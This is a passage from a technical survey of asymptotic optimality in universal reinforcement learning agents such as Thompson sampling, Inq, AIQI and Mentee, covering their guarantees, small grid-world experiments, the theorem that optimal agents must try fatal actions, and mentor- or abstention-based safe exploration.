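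So the values of these policies in $\mu$ and in the drawn environment $\rho$ differ by at most some small $\delta$, and

$$V^*_\mu = V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\mu \;\leq\; V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\rho + \delta \;\leq\; V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\rho + \delta \;\leq\; V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\mu + 2\delta .$$

The middle inequality holds because $\pi^*_\rho$ is the best policy in $\rho$. The agent therefore loses at most $2\delta$ by acting as if $\rho$ were the true environment. The probability of a bad draw goes to zero, so the expected gap does too. The argument does not work for a Bayes-optimal agent, which may never try the policies that are optimal in the surviving environments.

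Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, however. Leike and colleagues show this with an environment $\nu_\infty$ with two actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Repeating $\beta$ gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. Taking $\alpha$ gives 0 and moves the agent away from this reward. The agent can then return with $\beta$, which also gives 0, or take $\alpha$ again and lose another step. For each $k$, the class also contains an environment $\nu_k$ that is identical to $\nu_\infty$ until step $k$, after which two $\alpha$s in a row lead to a higher reward.

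Suppose $\nu_\infty$ is the true environment. The agent cannot rule out $\nu_k$ until it has tried two $\alpha$s after step $k$, so it keeps drawing such environments and searching for the reward. It follows the drawn environment's policy for a full horizon, so after the first $\alpha$ it must take the second. At that moment the optimal value is $\gamma/2$ and the agent's value is at most $\gamma^2/2$, a gap of at least $(\gamma - \gamma^2)/2$, or 0.045 for $\gamma = 0.9$. The searches become rarer, but with probability 1 this happens infinitely often. Leike and colleagues expect that an agent that draws a new environment at every step could be strongly optimal, given strong assumptions about the discount function.

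They left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal. Aslanides and colleagues and *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* both say it is, but they cite the 2016 paper, which proves only convergence in mean.

Without a condition on the horizon, Thompson sampling's average gap need not go to zero. One example uses the discount $1/(k(k+1))$ and the matching up-and-down environments from the previous section. Even if the true environment has no hidden reward, Thompson sampling infinitely often draws an environment that has one and makes the long search for it each time, which keeps the average gap from going to zero. Whether the average gap must go to zero appears to be open for horizons that grow more slowly than the agent's age, including the fixed horizon of geometric discounting.

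Convergence in mean is enough to prove that players converge to a Nash equilibrium when they all use Thompson sampling and do not know the game they are in (*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, 2025). In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

Optimistic agents, which Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter studied in a 2015 paper, can also be asymptotically optimal. They act as if the most rewarding plausible environment were the true one, so they either get the reward they expect or learn that they were wrong. Like Thompson sampling, they avoid actions they know to be suboptimal, even very informative ones, which makes both methods inefficient in some bandit problems.

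### Inq

Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter constructed the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. Like BayesExp, Inq explores to gain information, but it never commits to finishing an exploratory plan.

Inq considers "expeditions" of every length $m$. An expedition is the plan with the highest expected information gain over $m$ steps. At each step, Inq may take the action prescribed by an $m$-step expedition that began $k$ steps ago, for any $k$ below $m$. It does so with probability

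$$\rho_{m,k} = \min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta\, G_{m,k}\right\},$$

where $G_{m,k}$ is the information gain that the expedition promised at its start and $\eta$ is a constant. With the remaining probability, Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action. Each length $m$ has $m$ possible values of $k$, so the upper limits add up to $\sum_m 1/(m(m+1)) = 1$ and the probabilities never exceed 1 in total.

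To complete an expedition of $m$ steps, Inq must choose it at random $m$ times in a row. For a three-step expedition, each choice has a probability of at most 1/36, so Inq completes the expedition with a probability of at most 1/46,656. This exploration is slow, but it avoids the loss that Thompson sampling suffers in the example with $\alpha$ and $\beta$, because even in the middle of an expedition Inq is likely to return to the Bayes-optimal policy at the next step.

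The proof requires a prior with finite entropy, so Inq uses weights proportional to $2^{-(1+\varepsilon)K(\nu)}$ for some $\varepsilon > 0$, which penalise complexity slightly more than the standard $2^{-K(\nu)}$. The agent's expected information gain over its whole life cannot exceed the entropy of the prior. If $\rho$ is the probability of starting an $m$-step expedition, Inq completes the expedition with probability at least $\rho^m$, and the expedition's expected information gain is at least $\rho/\eta$. If $\rho$ did not go to zero, the total expected gain would be infinite. So $\rho$ goes to zero with probability 1 for every $m$, and the total probability of exploring does too.

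This can only happen if the information gain goes to zero. The agent would then learn almost nothing from even the most informative plan of length $m$, so the mixture's predictions for the next $m$ steps approach the truth under every plan. The horizon is bounded, so some fixed $m$ covers nearly all of the discount weight at every age. The Bayes-optimal action therefore becomes nearly optimal in the true environment, and Inq takes it with probability approaching 1.

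This corrects the table in Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper, which lists strong asymptotic optimality as impossible without limiting the claim to deterministic policies.

The proof does not carry over to unbounded horizons. Predictions for any fixed number of steps become accurate, but a growing horizon may always extend past the steps the agent has learned to predict. Cohen, Catt and Hutter "tenuously suspect" that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) repeated the question, which was still open.

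### Exploring at a constant rate

All these agents use explicit models of the environment. Most practical reinforcement learning is model-free, meaning the agent learns directly how much reward to expect from each action. Whether a model-free agent could be optimal in general environments was an open problem until Kim and Lee (2026) introduced AIQI in *A Model-Free Universal AI*.

For each available action, AIQI uses Bayesian prediction to estimate the discounted reward it will collect over the next $H$ steps if it takes that action now and then continues as usual. It takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with a small constant probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random.

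Single random steps are enough here because their probability never falls. With two actions and $\tau = 0.001$, AIQI makes any particular random choice with probability 0.0005, and three such choices in a row with probability of about one in eight billion. Because this tiny probability stays constant, every sequence of a given length keeps recurring, and the predictions become accurate for all of them. An agent that always picks the best next action according to accurate predictions of its own future reward ends up with a nearly optimal policy.

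Random actions cause a small permanent loss, so the gap never vanishes. Kim and Lee prove that for any $\varepsilon > 0$, suitable settings keep the gap at or below $\varepsilon$ from some point on, with probability 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, their theorem allows an exploration rate of at most 0.001.

The theorem assumes that AIQI's class of predictors contains the true distribution of its future rewards. This condition, called a grain of truth, is hard to meet because the rewards depend on the agent's own policy, which depends on its predictors. Kim and Lee meet it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. They also prove a similar guarantee for a version of Self-AIXI with added random exploration. Self-AIXI is an earlier agent that predicts its own actions. Their results cover geometric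 discounting and discounts that fall faster, so they do not settle the question about unbounded horizons.

### Small experiments

Researchers have tested approximations of several of these agents in grid-worlds, which are small mazes of square tiles. Aslanides and colleagues used 10 by 10 grids and averaged results over 50 runs. The agent could see only whether the adjacent tiles were walls, and it had to find a dispenser that gave a reward 75 per cent of the time.

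Thompson sampling did worse than an approximation of AIXI. Thompson sampling's planner looked only six steps ahead, so it had no useful plan whenever it sampled an environment where the dispenser was farther away. When it sampled one with a closer dispenser, the agent went to that tile and waited there. AIXI kept moving through the maze, because each empty tile it found made the unexplored tiles more likely to contain the dispenser. The difference shrank when both agents had 100 milliseconds per action and could plan ten steps ahead, because Thompson sampling plans faster by using a single environment.

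Cohen, Catt and Hutter added Inq to the same kind of test, again with 50 runs. On 10 by 10 grids, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling performed about equally well. On 20 by 20 grids, Inq matched BayesExp and did better than Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling often drew environments with a dispenser out of planning range and then moved at random.

These results are early evidence that exploring for information can work in practice, but they are little evidence for or against the theorems. The tests used a discount factor of 0.99, so the next six steps account for only about 6 per cent of the discount weight, and the agents planned over a small fraction of their effective horizon. AIXI's advantage over Thompson sampling also shows that an agent without the asymptotic guarantee can earn more reward in the short run than one with it.

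## What does asymptotic optimality cost, and is it the right standard?

Consider an environment with three actions. "Safe" gives a reward of 1/2, "good" gives 1, and "fatal" gives 0 then and at every later step, whatever the agent does. An agent that takes the fatal action at step 1 has a gap of 0 from step 2 on, because no policy could earn anything from there. An agent that always plays safe has a gap of 1/2 at every step. Only the first agent is asymptotically optimal in this environment, even though after 1,000 steps it has collected no reward and the second has collected 500.

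Lattimore and Hutter pointed this out themselves in 2011. They thought it "an unavoidable consequence" of learning where some mistakes are permanent. An example in Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) supports them. In one environment, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 and action $b$ leads to a reward of 0 forever. In the other, the two actions swap roles. An agent that does not know which environment it is in can only guess, so no policy does well from the start in both. If a criterion counted falling into any trap as failure, no agent could meet it in the class of all computable environments.

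### Regret and recoverability

Regret is a measure that does not forgive past mistakes. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ after $m$ steps is

$$R_m(\pi,\mu) = \sup_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_\mu\left[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\right] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\left[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\right],$$

the expected reward that the agent has lost by not following the best policy from step 1. Regret is sublinear if $R_m/m$ goes to zero. The trapped agent above loses 1 at every step, so its regret is linear.

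Leike and colleagues proved that a policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret in any recoverable environment, given some conditions on the discount. An environment is recoverable if

$$\sup_{\pi}\left|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\mu}_\mu\left[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\right] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\left[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\right]\right| \to 0 .$$

The first term is the value of acting optimally from step $t$ after acting optimally until then. The second is the value of switching to the optimal policy at step $t$ after following $\pi$. Recoverability means that the two values are almost equal when $t$ is large, however bad $\pi$ is.

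The discount weights must be positive, must never increase, and must give a horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age. The proof shows why the last condition matters. Let $d_k$ be the expected reward lost at step $k$ relative to the best policy for the first $m$ steps. Recoverability and optimality in mean together keep the discounted average of these losses below any chosen $\varepsilon$ from some step $t_0$ on. For any $\varepsilon$ up to 1/3, the undiscounted losses then satisfy

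$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} d_k \;\leq\; \varepsilon m + t_0 + 2H_m(\varepsilon),$$

where $H_m(\varepsilon)$ is the effective horizon at step $m$, leaving out a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $t_0 = 1{,}000$ and $m = 1{,}000{,}000$, the bound is about 11,000, or 1.1 per cent of the steps. If the horizon grew in proportion to age, the last term would never become negligible.

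Geometric discounting satisfies all three conditions but makes recoverability very demanding. Suppose that every mistake is followed by ten steps without reward, after which the agent can earn 1 per step again. With $\gamma = 0.9$, those ten steps carry 65 per cent of the remaining weight, so a mistake lowers the agent's value from 1 to 0.35, whether it happens at step 100 or step 1,000,000. The environment is therefore not recoverable, even though the agent can repair any mistake in ten steps. To make it recoverable, repairs would have to get faster as the agent grew older.

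A growing horizon removes this problem. Under the discount $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, ten steps starting at step 10,000 carry about 5 per cent of the remaining weight, and ten steps starting at step 1,000,000 carry about 0.5 per cent.

The regret theorem shows that asymptotic optimality is a reasonable standard in environments where agents can recover from their mistakes. It does not answer the objection about traps, because it assumes recoverability, which excludes them.

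### Trying everything, including the fatal action

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that asymptotic optimality comes close to requiring disaster, whereas the discussion so far has shown only that it permits disaster.

Their theorem makes a "No Heaven" assumption, which is that the agent's value in the true environment does not keep returning arbitrarily close to 1. Under this assumption, with probability 1, every event either happens to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if some kind of situation that a program can recognise recurs infinitely often, and some computable plan of fixed length, started from that situation, would cause the event with at least some fixed positive probability.

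If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either is destroyed or reaches a point after which no recognisable opportunity for its destruction keeps recurring. Cohen and his co-authors call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent with no way left to destroy itself would have lost most of its powers.

The proof shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose it keeps passing a button but presses it only 20 times. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the 21st press and then gives a reward of 1 forever. The agent's experience fits both environments, so the agent behaves the same way in both. In the second environment, the optimal value is 1 whenever the agent stands at the button, but the agent's value stays below 1 by a margin that does not vanish. This contradicts strong optimality.

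The agent therefore presses the button infinitely often. The argument extends by induction to plans of any length. If each press has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 presses is below 0.7 per cent, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

A weakly optimal agent has slightly more freedom, because it may neglect situations that take up a vanishing share of its steps. If the button appears only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the theorem does not imply that the agent must press it. The agent must still try everything in situations that take up a lasting share of its steps.

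Accepting a small permanent gap $\varepsilon$ does not help either. The same proof works as long as the agent's value stays more than $\varepsilon$ below 1. AIQI, the model-free agent of Kim and Lee, has such a guarantee and explores at a constant rate. If it had two actions, one of them always fatal, and an exploration rate of 0.001, it would take the fatal action after about 2,000 steps on average.

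BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq all try everything even without the No Heaven assumption. Leike and Hutter objected in 2015 that BayesExp must take actions that it knows are probably "extremely costly or dangerous". Leike and colleagues added that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it contains "hidden treasure".

The theorem doesn't limit how long the agent can survive, and one that explores as slowly as Inq might last a very long time. The theorem also covers harmless events, and it is no cause for alarm for a chess program, which has no actions that could destroy it. But where fatal actions remain available, a better exploration method cannot solve the problem, because the proof assumes nothing about the agent except asymptotic optimality. One of the authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never jumped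 to find out, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have to.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. It usually takes the Bayes-optimal action, but sometimes it defers to a mentor, perhaps a human, who chooses the action instead. The probability of deferring depends on how much Mentee expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's policy from watching the mentor for $m$ steps. As with Inq, many values of $m$ contribute to this probability.

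Mentee has two guarantees if its horizon is bounded, its priors have finite entropy, and the true environment and the mentor's policy are among those it considers possible. With probability 1, the probability of deferring goes to zero, and

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\left(V^{\text{Mentee}}_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^{\text{mentor}}_\mu(h_{<t})\right) \geq 0 .$$

In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and may do better. The argument is much the same as for Inq. Mentee eventually predicts the results of the mentor's policy correctly, so if its own policy did worse, it would detect this and switch.

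The experiments placed Mentee in 10 by 10 grids with reward dispensers and traps. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor, and deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of its steps. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps. The comparison did not include an approximation of AIXI, so it does not show whether Mentee does better than a Bayesian agent that declines to explore.

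Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but its other actions may not be. A mentor may avoid a dangerous action without showing why, and Mentee may later take that action because its model wrongly predicts a good result. Even if this mistake left Mentee in a trap, its guarantee would still hold. Like asymptotic optimality, the guarantee compares values from wherever the agent has ended up, and the mentor could do no better from inside the trap.

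### No promise about any finite time

Asymptotic optimality also doesn't constrain what the agent does over any finite number of steps. Under geometric discounting, an agent can act as badly as possible for a million steps, then start a strongly asymptotically optimal policy as if it were at step 1, and the gap between its value and the optimal value will still go to zero. This is because what remains of a computable environment after a million steps is also a computable environment.

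With $\gamma = 0.9$, however, two policies that agree on the first 44 steps differ by at most 0.01 in starting value, whatever they do afterwards. Asymptotic optimality therefore depends on how the agent behaves in a part of the future that hardly affects its value at the start. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this tension between the criterion and discounting.

No guarantee with a fixed deadline can hold for all computable environments, although one would be more useful. Suppose a policy's value stayed less than 0.01 below the optimum in every such environment from step one billion on. In environment A, a safe action always gives 1/2 and a second action gives 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, trying the second action once lowers the value by 0.05, so at step one billion the policy can try it with a probability of at most 20 per cent. Environment B is identical until that step, when the second action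 starts to give 1. The policy has seen nothing that distinguishes B from A, so its value in B is at most 0.6, while the optimum is 1.

Any rate of convergence would therefore have to depend on the environment. Leike and colleagues do not prove a rate, and they consider concrete rates "likely impossible" for such large classes. Their regret theorem is also asymptotic. Lattimore and Hutter concede that in practice people usually care about more immediate behaviour.

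### Exploration that a Bayesian would refuse

Exploration can be wasteful even where nothing is dangerous. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit with $n+1$ arms. Arm 1 always gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$. Of the other $n$ arms, one gives 1 and the rest give 0, but the agent does not know which one gives 1. Take $n = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, with all 100 possibilities equally likely.

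The Bayes-optimal agent pulls arm 1 forever. Testing another arm has a 1 in 100 chance of raising its reward by 0.01 per step, and a 99 in 100 chance of losing it 0.99 on that pull. Its regret over the first 100 steps is 1. Thompson sampling never pulls arm 1, because arm 1 is not the best arm in any of the 100 possible bandits. If it draws a new bandit after every pull, it tries the other arms until it finds the one that gives 1, which takes about 50 pulls on average, so its regret is about 50. If it kept each draw for a 44-step horizon, its regret over the first 100 steps would be about 98.

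After that, Thompson sampling earns 0.01 more per step than the Bayes-optimal agent and needs about 5,000 steps to make up its loss. At $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards that late are worth practically nothing, so Thompson sampling's starting value is about 0.1, against 0.99 for the Bayes-optimal agent. Thompson sampling is still asymptotically optimal here, while the Bayes-optimal agent is not, because its gap of 0.01 is permanent.

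Changing the prior can reduce this waste. If the environment class contains the Bayesian mixture $\xi$ itself, the designer can give $\xi$ a prior weight of, say, 0.99, and this weight stays the same whatever the agent observes. Thompson sampling then draws $\xi$ 99 per cent of the time and acts Bayes-optimally when it does. The other draws preserve its asymptotic guarantee, but they also mean that the agent still eventually tries everything.

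### Going back to Bayes-optimality

If asymptotic optimality is both dangerous and wasteful, one could return to Bayes-optimal agents and choose the prior carefully. Cohen and colleagues are somewhat sympathetic to this approach and, given their theorem, say it is reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring.

They illustrate it with an agent that can always earn 1/2 and suspects that a second action may start to give 1 at some unknown step. It initially assigns probability 1/2 to this never happening and 1/4 to the action already working. With $\gamma = 0.9$, trying the action at the start has an expected value of at least 0.59, so the agent explores. If it tries at step 100 and fails, the probability that the action will never work rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, less than the 0.5 it can earn for certain, so it stops exploring.

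Recent work on universal agents is divided on whether asymptotic optimality is the right standard. *From AGI to ASI* presents AIXI as resolving the conflict between exploration and reward "automatically, or rather, implicitly". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* treats AIXI's lack of asymptotic optimality as a defect that Thompson sampling can alleviate.

Michael Cohen responds to the proposal by arguing that almost any policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors support this, since they can make an agent follow nearly any computable policy that earns some reward. We can therefore infer little about how an agent balances learning against safety from the fact that it is Bayes-optimal. In the earlier example with the lucky and unlucky environments, a Bayes-optimal agent never takes the risk if its designer puts the chance of success at 0.4,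 but takes it at once if the designer puts it at 0.6.

This is a strong argument against treating Bayes-optimality as proof that an agent is good, but a weaker one against using it to choose actions. A designer who knows that jumping off a cliff is fatal can put that knowledge into the prior, whereas asymptotic optimality requires the agent to test it anyway. But when nobody knows an action's risks well, whether a Bayes-optimal agent tries it depends on a prior that the designer may have little basis for choosing.

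Maximising an expected value raises a further problem when outcomes are irreversible. If the chance of success is 0.6, the risky action has an expected value of 0.6, but each run yields either 1 forever or 0 forever. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) calls a reward process non-ergodic when the average over many runs can differ from the average over time in one run. (Hutter uses "ergodic" in a different sense for Markov decision processes.) The tutorial reviews three strategies for handling such rewards.

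### What safe learning has to assume

An agent with a good model of its environment could explore only where it is unsure of the reward but sure that no lasting harm will follow. A cook does this when trying a new combination of familiar ingredients, unsure how the dish will taste but confident that it will not kill anyone. This is a sensible way to explore, but it cannot make an agent asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, because in some of them the only route to a high reward looks deadly. It also needs some assumption about how far past experience carries over to new cases, since in some computable environments the thousandth dish is fatal even though it looks as harmless as the 999 before it.

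Several researchers have used such assumptions to prove guarantees that count falling into a trap as a failure. Kosoy lets the agent hand individual decisions to an advisor who never enters a trap and takes an optimal action with at least some small probability. The agent acts alone only when it is confident that an action is safe. Its regret, measured from the start and scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is at most proportional to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, so the bound halves when $1-\gamma$ shrinks by a factor of 16. The result covers only a finite set of possible environments, each a finite-state Markov decision process.

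In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) allow infinitely many states. They criticise asymptotic optimality for counting an agent in "Hell" as successful, and instead compare the agent's total reward with what a mentor would have earned from the same starting state. Their agent asks the mentor for help whenever its state is too different from those in which it has asked before. They assume that advice from one state remains nearly as good in similar states.

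Over $T$ steps, both the regret and the number of requests for help then grow more slowly than $T$. For states described by $n$ numbers, the bounds grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds for a million steps are about 32,000 when $n=1$ and 530,000 when $n=10$, so the guarantee is weak for complicated environments. The agent must also observe the full state and measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues admit is a major unsolved problem.

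Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, give the agent a safe option instead of a mentor. In each round, the agent sees an input and either abstains, which gives a reward of 0, or acts, which gives a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. Acting is beneficial for familiar inputs, and its reward changes only gradually as inputs become less familiar. The agent acts only on inputs close enough to the familiar ones, and stops where the evidence shows that acting does harm. If the inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the agent's regret is sublinear.

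Liaw and Plaut also prove that this caution is necessary. For some distributions of inputs, an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. But caution also fails if every input is very unfamiliar, because the agent cannot act safely and learns nothing by abstaining.
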